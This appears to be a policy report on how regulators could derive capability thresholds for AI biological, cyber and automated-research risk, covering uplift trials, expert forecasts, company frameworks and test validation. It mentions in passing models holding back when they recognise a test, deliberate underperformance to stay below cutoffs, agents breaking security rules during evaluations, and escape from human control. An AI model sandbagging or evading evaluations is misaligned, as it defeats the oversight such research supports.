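Raising the cutoff would give a threshold that models have not yet crossed, but the new number would lack the old one's justification. Matching specialists is at least a recognisable level of skill, whereas nobody knows what a model that scores 70 percent on the VCT would enable a novice to do. A harder test would need a new group of experts, and as models improve, fewer people can write questions that the models get wrong or grade the answers reliably. Even the top score among Dyno's 57 participants may soon be too low to use as a cutoff.

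The same problem affects tests of automated AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk in that area as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated.

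## Can a cutoff be derived for harms that have never happened?

Engineers have long estimated the chances of disasters that almost never happen. Jackson and colleagues recount how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a catastrophic reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. The method works because smaller failures, such as broken pumps and valves, happen often enough for engineers to count.

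A regulator who breaks down the risk of a biological attack that kills thousands of people will find that the parts have no record either. Analysts can eventually correct a bad estimate of cybercrime by checking it against past attacks. In biology, as Anterola and colleagues point out, hardly anyone has attempted a sophisticated modern attack, nobody has observed one succeed end to end, and the death toll is hypothetical. They call this a difference of kind, not degree. Surveying experts more carefully can narrow the estimates, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

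Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, has a similar gap. Researchers have years of data on how fast AI improves, but no example of the harm they fear from a sudden acceleration.

### Obstacles in a row

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and classify each by whether the main obstacle is a lack of information, hard-to-get materials, or the need for hands-on skill. The attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is found by multiplying the chances at each stage, as in the cyber models. Chatbots mostly supply information, and most existing tests measure knowledge.

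An invented example with one stage of each type shows the consequences.

| Situation | Information | Materials | Hands-on skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| AI supplies all the information | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| AI also doubles the chance of having the skill | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| AI supplies all the information, and there are three ways to get the materials | 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.4% |

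Perfect information raises the chance of success fivefold, to 0.5 percent. Beyond that point, improving a model's knowledge adds no risk, because 199 out of 200 attackers still fail for lack of materials or skill. A regulator who bases a cutoff on a knowledge test could therefore be tracking score increases that no longer raise the risk.

This is only partly reassuring, because the harm per success is so large. With one attempt a year and a million deaths per success, raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 percent adds 4,000 expected deaths a year.

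Alternative routes weaken the reassurance further. If there are three independent ways to get the materials, each with a 0.1 chance of working, an attacker who can try them all has a 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27, chance of getting them. A risk model that included only one route would understate that chance by nearly a factor of three. Anterola and colleagues think that both obtaining materials and carrying out the attack may have alternative routes, but they leave open how many are realistic for a given attacker.

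The hard stages may also get easier. AI tools already help design biological molecules, and some systems guide laboratory robots or people at the bench, which could turn problems of skill into problems of information. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Brent and McKelvey dispute how much of a barrier hands-on skill is even now. The Boston laboratory trial suggests that it was still a substantial barrier for novices in mid-2025. Anterola and colleagues treat the protection that the hard stages provide as temporary and want somebody to monitor it.

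### The missing indicator

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues based their cutoff on a simulated corporate network. To find a biological equivalent, they applied SaferAI's three criteria for benchmarks, which require a test to be unsaturated, accepted by outside researchers and relevant to the risk. For a cutoff like the cyber one, a relevant test must cover the whole chain of stages. No available biological test meets all three criteria.

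| Test | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Covers only one skilled stage |
| Long written questions about biological threats | Saturated; covers only information |
| Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | Nearly saturated; covers only some stages |
| TroubleshootingBench, a newer test from OpenAI | Other companies have not adopted it; covers only some stages |
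| Dyno's sequence-design test | Only Anthropic has used it; covers only one stage |
| Uplift trials with experts | Only Anthropic runs them, and outsiders cannot repeat them |

The expert trials come closest, since Anterola and colleagues count them as covering almost the whole chain. That seems generous, because participants in the trials described earlier wrote protocols but did not carry them out. The results are also noisy, and Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The groups were small, and Anterola and colleagues add that a model may hold back if it recognises a test.

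They therefore describe what a cutoff would look like without setting one. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates into a range for the overall uplift. Extra safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of that range passed a figure fixed in advance, such as the twofold uplift that Anthropic once used as a signal. The uplift would also have to come from the hard stages, because otherwise large gains in information alone could trigger the safeguards.

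Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious, perhaps more than it looks. In the pooled estimate from the Boston trial, the 90th percentile of the uplift is roughly 2.1, so a result compatible with no uplift would exceed a cutoff of 2. Anterola and colleagues also say that the uplift at the hard stages should be statistically significant, which the Boston result was not. Greater uncertainty makes the 90th-percentile condition easier to meet and significance harder to reach, so a regulator would have to decide which condition takes priority when the evidence is thin, as it usually will be.

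The cutoff would also target a different scale of harm from the one in the law. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths in one incident, while the companies' biological thresholds cover weapons that could kill far more people. A cutoff designed for the larger disasters could miss a model that makes the smaller ones more likely.

### Asking for the whole link at once

A regulator who lacks estimates for each stage can ask experts to estimate the harm directly from the test score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then repeated the estimate under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular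 ability. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
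| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If AI matches the best virologists, the risk rises by 1.2 percentage points, which means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. If the regulator's limit were 1,000, she could set the cutoff at the best team's score and tell a court how many deaths it represents. None of the developers' biology cutoffs has a published estimate like this.

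However, the estimates do not seem to distinguish much between abilities. Answering written questions as well as the best virologists is a much weaker sign of danger than enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, yet the median expert gave it a slightly higher risk. Several other abilities raised the estimates by about the same amount. The experts may have been reacting to the idea of alarmingly capable AI, in which case the 1.5 percent has little to do with this particular test. Setting a cutoff would require estimates that change sensibly as the score rises.

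A conditional forecast can also include risk that the condition itself doesn't cause. If AI matched top virologists by early 2026, it would probably have improved quickly at many other things too, and some of the extra risk could come from those improvements.

The condition had already been met. Williams and colleagues tested teams of virologists after the survey and found that OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, which most survey participants had not expected before 2030. Taken at face value, the median expert's answers therefore implied a yearly risk of 1.5 percent. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later that year, the median was still 0.3 percent. The groups and the definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, and developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime. Even so, the regulator can't assume that experts will believe their own conditional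 forecasts once the condition is met.

Medians also hide disagreement. Suppose two of Parry and colleagues' forecasters, one who puts the yearly risk at 0.005 percent and one who puts it at 1 percent, both think that a model with a certain score makes an outbreak five times as likely. With 100,000 deaths per outbreak, the first expects 20 extra deaths a year and the second expects 4,000. A limit of 1,000 extra deaths a year would allow the model on the first estimate and forbid it on the second.

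### Building the estimate from parts

Breaking the question into parts at least shows where experts disagree. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) considers only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with various levels of education by the shares who could make a virus, would try and would not be stopped, then by the chance that the virus spreads and the number of deaths if it does. He drew on past cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events.

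He then supposes that a trial finds AI enables 10 more of every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that AI can also help produce a satisfactory plan of attack. He thinks about one in 100 could do it without AI, and he assumes a graduate would be twice as likely to try with AI.

| Estimate | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
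| Righetti, without this AI | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) |
| Righetti, with this AI | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers, without this AI | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
| Reviewers, with this AI | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, and the ranges cover 90 percent of the probability. The reviewers had read Righetti's analysis, so the agreement between the medians is weaker evidence than it appears. Righetti was also a researcher on the 2025 survey, so the similar baselines in the two studies are not independent either.

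The regulator could try to work backwards from the table to a cutoff. On Righetti's central estimate, ten percentage points of uplift and the planning help together add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If the harm rose in proportion to the uplift, a limit of 1,000 deaths a year would correspond to an uplift of only 0.8 points. By the trial-size formula given earlier, detecting a rise from 1 percent to 1.8 percent would take about 2,500 people in each group. The reviewers' medians give a cutoff of about 1.7 points, which would still take about 800 people in each group to detect, compared with fewer than 80 in the Boston trial.

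A cutoff derived in this way would therefore be too small to measure in any trial anyone is likely to run. Whoever sets the cutoff would have to accept a higher limit on deaths, or use a measurable sign of danger that converts less neatly into deaths.

### Thresholds on the pace of progress

Anterola and colleagues do not try to estimate harm from automated AI research. They consider an estimate infeasible because there is no precedent and no single path from the capability to a disaster. They worry that faster progress would leave defenders less time to prepare for each new model. It could also make models harder to understand, and so more likely to escape human control.

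The leading companies already define their thresholds by pace. OpenAI's refers to a generation's worth of model improvement achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's requires two years of normal progress in one year, with automated research plausibly a large part of the reason. Google DeepMind's requires progress to be "substantially accelerating" from historical rates but gives no number.

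Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of five times the normal pace for at least three months. Three months at that pace produces 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual, so the threshold is compatible with all three wordings. Anthropic's doubling also produces 12 extra months of progress, but over a year, which leaves more time to react.

To measure the pace, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. They compare how fast a company's score rises between models with its rate in an earlier period:

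pace = (new score − old score) ÷ years between the two releases

The earlier period has to stay fixed. If the baseline kept moving forward, progress could accelerate steadily for years without ever looking unusual.

They applied this to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from an Anthropic system card that were based on benchmarks the company chose. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the baseline of about 16 points a year between two earlier Claude models. To reach five times the baseline, Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175.

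A pace of 2.7 is still faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. Over 134 days it amounts to about seven extra months of progress, so the company could say the acceleration had not lasted long enough. It could also attribute the acceleration to something other than automation, such as more computing power. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research have jumped too, and whether the company used more computing power than its trend would predict. The first check has become harder because Anthropic's later models saturated its most concrete tests of AI research.

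A company could also affect the result by choosing when to release a model. A model that was at exactly five times the normal pace after 134 days would fall to about 4.1 times if the company held it back another 30 days. Auditors would therefore need to know when the model became available inside the company. Even then, the threshold measures the progress that led to a model, not how much that model will speed up the next one.

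The biggest drawback is that the threshold is no longer tied to harm. Fifteen months of progress in three months might do little damage if defenders can adapt quickly, and a lot if they need a year to respond to each advance. The index doesn't measure how quickly defenders can respond. If a company asked why the threshold was five times and not three, the regulator could answer only that OpenAI chose five and that the other wordings are compatible with it. As with OSHA's first benzene limit, the number would be easier to defend if Congress had ordered the agency to adopt it.

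Forecasts might partly fill this gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters about major harms under different scenarios of AI progress, which allows a partial estimate of the extra risk from rapid progress. Those estimates would have the same weaknesses as the epidemic forecasts.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

Righetti argues that numbers show how uncertain people are and which assumptions they disagree about. Two experts who both call a model "concerning" may differ a thousandfold in their estimates and not know it until they write them down. Decision-makers also have to compare the risk with the cost of safeguards, which is hard to do without numbers. Jackson and colleagues similarly complain that research on catastrophic AI risks has developed sophisticated scenarios but few ways to tell which ones matter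 most.

Sceptics can point to the history of such estimates, some of which Righetti himself recounts. In a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at 50 percent. Whether or not an attack followed, that single outcome could not show whether 50 percent was right. Bunn and Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper, reports an informal conference survey in which the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. The paper warns that its estimates are initial guesses and not precise measures, but people can easily quote the 2 percent figure without that warning.

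Experience is unlikely to correct the estimates soon. If the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.3 percent, there is a 94 percent chance of seeing none in 20 years. If it is 1.5 percent, the chance is still 74 percent. Twenty years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one, even though they differ by a factor of five.

Both sides seem right about different uses of the numbers. Righetti's figures are precise enough for a decision that would be the same anywhere in his range. Combining the low ends of his two ranges gives about 1,000 additional expected deaths a year from the AI he describes, and combining the high ends gives about 270,000. A regulator who would require safeguards to prevent 100 deaths a year can act on this without knowing which figure is correct. If her limit were 10,000, the estimate would not help her decide. Choosing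 between cutoffs of 60 and 70 percent on a test requires a much more precise estimate than either of those decisions.

A compromise is to report risk in broad bands and list the assumptions behind each. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that does this for AI, adapted from the tradition of risk assessment that began with nuclear reactors. Bands would make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but a company whose model fell near the edge of a band would still dispute where the edge was. An American regulator who had erred towards caution would have some protection in that dispute if courts followed Justice Stevens's opinion on benzene. It would be harder for her to defend the limit as the precise result of a calculation.

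## How much of the published thresholds rests on judgment, and does that matter?

Expert estimates of biological harm are too rough to show whether a cutoff belongs at 60 or 70 percent, so the regulator might look at how AI companies chose theirs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework. If one of them had derived a cutoff from an estimate of harm, she could borrow both the number and the reasoning. Anthropic came closest with its uplift figures, but it has not published the analysis behind them.

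### What the companies have written down

Few frameworks put a number on the point at which extra safeguards begin.

| Company | Example of a threshold | Harm the company wants to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift for cyberattacks that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Severe harm", without a definition |
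| Meta | A model can take over a well-defended corporate network from start to finish | Named outcomes, such as widespread losses from fraud |
| xAI | Capability levels in a draft, missing from the final version | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage |

Much of the table comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which SaferAI scored all twelve companies. SaferAI finished before February 2026, so the scores don't reflect later revisions. It found that no company defines the risk it will accept by both severity and probability. OpenAI and xAI specify how severe a disaster would have to be, but not the maximum probability they would accept.

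OpenAI's threshold for AI progress, five times the normal pace, is the only one in the table with a number. OpenAI's reason is that progress that fast could produce new risks faster than the company can find and deal with them. That is a sensible worry, but it would support a threshold of four or six times the normal pace about as well.

Companies are more willing to give numbers for things that are easy to count. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to testing its models every three months, or whenever performance rises sixfold. Amazon names the encryption standards that protect its models. NVIDIA's definition of risk, likelihood times severity times "observability", resembles the formula the regulator needs, but SaferAI could not see how the score relates to any particular scenario.

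Some companies instead offer threat models, which explain how a harm could happen. Meta describes scenarios that could lead to each disaster on its list, and xAI sets out five steps on the way to a biological or chemical weapon. These threat models don't include probabilities, so they can justify having a threshold for biological weapons but not choosing one cutoff over another.

Google DeepMind has revised its thresholds several times. In 2025, it announced that its assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) added a new type of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external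 accountability.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has cutoffs in the regulator's sense. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model takes a set of automated tests before release. For each test, OpenAI has chosen an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached the High or Critical level. The framework does not list these scores.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory trial or probing by outside experts. Its conclusion "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a score above the cutoff is not decisive. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

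OpenAI's two current frameworks suggest that it did not derive its thresholds from a quantity of harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers disasters that kill or gravely injure thousands of people. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as SB 53, covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The minimum harm in the first framework is at least 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. Yet both documents use the same wording for the biological threshold for helping novices and for the highest cyberattack threshold. One capability might make both sizes of disaster more likely. But if OpenAI had worked backwards from a limit on harm, such a large difference would probably have changed at least one threshold.

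The newer document also reports that OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not include the estimates.

Astra is the clearest example of OpenAI's judgment in practice. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. OpenAI concluded that the evidence "all together" put Astra at the Critical level.

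The conclusion seems well founded, and it rested on better evidence than a perfect score on a test the model might have memorised, so judgment improved the decision here. But OpenAI did not say what result on any of these tests would have left Astra below the threshold, and an official judging a rival's slightly weaker model could not work that out from the account.

### SaferAI's marks

SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks leave open. It drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on each. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance.

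| Company | Overall mark | Mark for analysing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |

The part on analysing risk includes the criteria closest to the regulator's problem. Meta got the highest mark for stating how much risk the company will accept, 22 percent, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in every area. OpenAI got 16 percent, losing marks because it defines severe harm but gives no acceptable probability, and xAI got 13 percent. On numeric cutoffs for capabilities, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Almost all the companies got zero for seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

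The marks are also judgments, as SaferAI acknowledges. It calls its criteria an aspirational benchmark, so low marks partly reflect how new the field is. Earlier ratings by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, because they counted evidence besides the frameworks. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

For the regulator, the bigger limitation is that SaferAI checked only that a commitment exists, without judging its quality. A company could improve its mark by publishing an arbitrary cutoff of 60 percent, or by setting a cutoff so high that no dangerous model would reach it. SaferAI's finding that no company states an acceptable probability doesn't have this weakness, since anyone can check it by reading the documents.

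### What the tests can support

Judgment matters more when tests give unclear answers, and Ho and Berg (2025) found this to be true of the biological tests of eight developers in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's, and models had already reached top scores on most of the public ones.

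Some of the tests also seemed poorly suited to measuring the danger. In one common test of laboratory protocols, the model has to find errors inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct versions. Ho and Berg thought such tests were better at ruling danger out than at showing that it exists.

They could say little about the other tests because the developers described them briefly. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details could help an attacker, but developers also left out harmless information, such as the range of possible scores or how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they ran biological tests. Readers also rarely learned how one company's model did on another company's test, so they could not compare how strict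 the cutoffs were.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants agreed that companies should justify their thresholds, but reached no consensus on how to justify a particular one. They generally wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify, that governments can enforce, and that account for uncertainty. Participants were also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but the summary of what they agreed on does not mention this.

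The survey did not ask directly whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was. Some participants still raised doubts because of measurement problems. The survey is also more than two years old, but no evidence since then has given experts an obvious method to agree on.

### The case against the companies' judgment

The wording of the thresholds leaves plenty of room for disagreement. For example, OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether a model provides "meaningful" help. In the Boston laboratory trial, the pooled estimate was that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful at a typical task. Careful readers could disagree about whether that is meaningful, and OpenAI's definition includes no way to settle the question.

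The company that interprets a threshold's wording also faces delays and expensive safeguards if it crosses that threshold. Participants in a survey by Schuett and colleagues worried that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Ho and Berg raised a similar concern about testing and would put more trust in outside evaluators, such as government institutes.

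Competition adds to the pressure to relax safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a disaster. Fewer models will meet that description as other companies catch up, which is a weakness of any comparison with rivals.

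Companies can also change a threshold after a model has passed it. SaferAI notes that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI had not committed to the draft, and the timing doesn't show why it removed them. As with Anthropic's relaxed limit on critical failures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was correcting a mistake or lowering its standards.

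OpenAI's Critical level raises the same difficulty. In 2025 the company promised to halt development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. By 18 August 2026 it was still rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it placed Astra at Critical under the existing wording. By then it had paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the new safeguards became adequate, which the company judged for itself.

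A forum post on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already argued that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI has since reported that, in its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests that used tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. But OpenAI did not say what percentage would be enough.

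Companies also have a legal reason to avoid numeric thresholds unless someone requires them. SaferAI reports that under California's SB 53, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promised safeguards at a score of 60 has plainly broken its promise if its model scores 63 and it releases the model without them, but a company that promised safeguards for "meaningful" help can argue that the help was not meaningful.

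### Measuring what can be measured

Defenders of the current approach answer that companies can already measure capability, but nobody can reliably measure harm. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it can test for abilities that correlate strongly with the potential for severe harm. It adds that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. If companies had to wait for a good estimate of expected deaths, they would have no thresholds for biological weapons.

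Cohere, a Canadian developer, drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of evidence. Its framework excludes AI systems that act independently and copy themselves, because studies of the likelihood of harm are not yet mature. Developers can treat the difficulty of estimating harm as a reason to rely on capabilities or as a reason to ignore a danger.

The speed at which models improve gives the defence some support. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on a set of hacking exercises, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. Any cutoff from 28 to 76 percent would have separated the two models. When scores jump this far between releases, a rough cutoff will usually lead to the same decision as a carefully calculated one.

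A regulator can tolerate less imprecision because she deals with many developers, and some of their models will fall between 28 and 76. She also needs a measurement that other people can check. OpenAI has proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, which is convenient, but outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own values because they come from its internal code. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are also hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI can still use its values to track its progress, but they could not yet support a rule for all developers.

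### Acting before the proof

A second defence is that a precautionary trigger needs no proof of harm, which is why OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. In December 2025 it was planning as though every new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. The precaution proved right for Astra, because further tests confirmed the Critical level less than four weeks after OpenAI's warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

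Ho and Berg reached a similar view of Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. They still considered the decision largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and better evidence would have required much more demanding studies.

The reasoning depends on the costs being unequal. Suppose, with invented figures, that safeguards cost a company $20 million, and that releasing a dangerous model without them would do $500 million of expected harm. If the safeguards would prevent all of it, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds:

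$20 million ÷ $500 million = 4%

The company needs some reason to think that the chance is above 4 percent, though it does not need to know whether it is 10 percent or 60. "Cannot rule out" is not enough, because it could describe a chance of 1 percent or of 40. A precautionary approach therefore allows a rougher estimate of harm, but still requires one.

This defence works well for a voluntary policy, since the company bears most of the cost of its precautions and can drop them if better evidence arrives. A regulator would impose the cost on others. European courts would expect her to have a scientific assessment, and in the United States her position would be strongest under a statute that puts the burden of proof on developers.

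A statute requiring safeguards unless the developer can rule out the danger would also give developers a reason to test. When a rule applies only to models with a proven capability, a developer benefits from testing badly or not at all. Under this statute, the four developers that had published nothing about biological tests would have to apply the safeguards until they produced some evidence. The drawback is that capable but harmless models would be hard to clear, because so many tests are saturated.

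### Estimates that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues advise that risk estimates should inform a threshold without dictating it. OpenAI's governance framework roughly fits this advice, since the company estimates probabilities but bases its decisions on descriptions of capability and staff judgment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public.

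American courts have not demanded an exact calculation, so they might accept a binding rule built on the same idea if the regulator published the estimate and explained why she departed from it. She could not keep the estimate private, as the companies do, because nobody could then check whether it had informed the decision. Even if OpenAI's estimates are excellent, a rival has no reason to accept a limit based on them.

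Any rule will leave some room for discretion. When OpenAI's leaders proposed shared industry-wide standards in November 2026, the company conceded that interpreting them would "inevitably require some degree of judgment". That judgment would be less one-sided if someone other than the developer had the final say.

### Numbers as targets

The remaining defence of judgment is that fixed numbers invite gaming. If safeguards begin at 60 percent, a company has a reason to aim for 59. It could train the model to do worse on that test, or make little effort to draw out its abilities. Some participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey raised this objection to limits on computing power. A committee that looks at all the evidence is harder to mislead with one low score.

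This is a good argument against relying on a single test, but a weak one for keeping cutoffs secret. The developer knows its cutoffs, so secrecy only stops outsiders from noticing that a model has scored just below one. In a company policy, the main protection against gaming is the committee's good faith, and publishing the numbers would help others judge whether the committee is acting in good faith.

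Unlike a company testing its own models, a regulator could publish the cutoff of 60 percent but keep the questions from developers, so that they could not train for the test. The regulator would have to replace the questions whenever they leaked, much as OpenAI replaced ExploitBench, and check each time that 60 percent was as hard to reach on the new set as on the old one.

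## How could a claimed link between score and harm be checked?

Keeping the test questions secret would stop developers from training for them, but it would not show that a model scoring 60 percent is dangerous. To defend that claim, the regulator would need evidence that the test measures troubleshooting skill, that scores predict how much a model helps people in trials, that trial results predict what attackers achieve, and that the harm in her risk model matches recorded harm. Researchers call this validation. Most existing checks concern the test itself.

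### Does the test measure the skill?

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) takes its standards from psychometrics, the study of how to test people. A test has construct validity if it captures the ability it is meant to measure, which includes covering the different parts of that ability. For example, questions about failed experiments leave out the choice of approach and materials, where many participants in the Boston laboratory trial got stuck. Scores should also correlate much more with scores on other tests of laboratory skill than with scores on unrelated tests. If a model's troubleshooting score simply tracks its scores on everything else, the regulator may be measuring general ability rather than troubleshooting skill.

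A test can give consistent scores and still fail these checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, warns that such a test may leave out part of the skill it is meant to measure. The survey cites a review in which 27 percent of benchmarks relied partly on tasks that were convenient to collect.

Evaluators can also read the log, which records what an AI agent did at each step of a test. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), an agent may score well while breaking rules that would apply in real use, such as security policies. A low score may come from a limit on the agent's budget rather than a lack of skill. The regulator could require this check for every model, since running the test already produces the logs.

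### Do scores predict trial results?

To find out whether a score predicts how much a model helps people, researchers need a score and a trial result for each of several models. Anthropic has published a few such pairs. Claude Opus 4 beat Sonnet 4 on the long virology tasks and in the written uplift trial, but with only two models, the two rankings would agree by chance half the time.

If somebody ran two trials a year, as METR proposes, the regulator would have six pairs of score and uplift measurements after three years. With six pairs, the correlation between score and uplift would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and by then the earliest models would be long out of date.

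The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmarks often overestimate how useful AI systems are in real settings, which is some reason to expect a weak link between score and harm. The check is not yet possible for models that might escape human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves it out because researchers have no established measure to compare the tests with.

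### Do trials predict attacks?

SaferAI points out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. But the limit is very loose, because it would take about 1,000 years without an attack to make a yearly chance of 0.3 percent look unlikely (0.997^1,000 is about 5 percent).

A trial can still check part of a risk model. Suppose the regulator's experts predict that a model scoring 60 percent doubles novices' success at a laboratory task. If a large trial finds no gain, the regulator should replace their estimate. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation and suggest comparing trial results with a risk model's estimates before adding the results to the model. SaferAI hopes to register its predictions for cyber uplift trials in advance, which would stop it from adjusting them afterwards. These checks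 would show whether volunteers gain as much as the experts predicted, but criminals might gain more or less.

Real attempts at cyberattacks provide some evidence. SaferAI thinks that security firms and frequent targets such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon might notice if one stage of an attack began to succeed more often. One of its models predicts that certain gangs will each launch substantially more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. SaferAI expects the rise to be large enough for these observers to see, so the prediction could be tested against what they observe.

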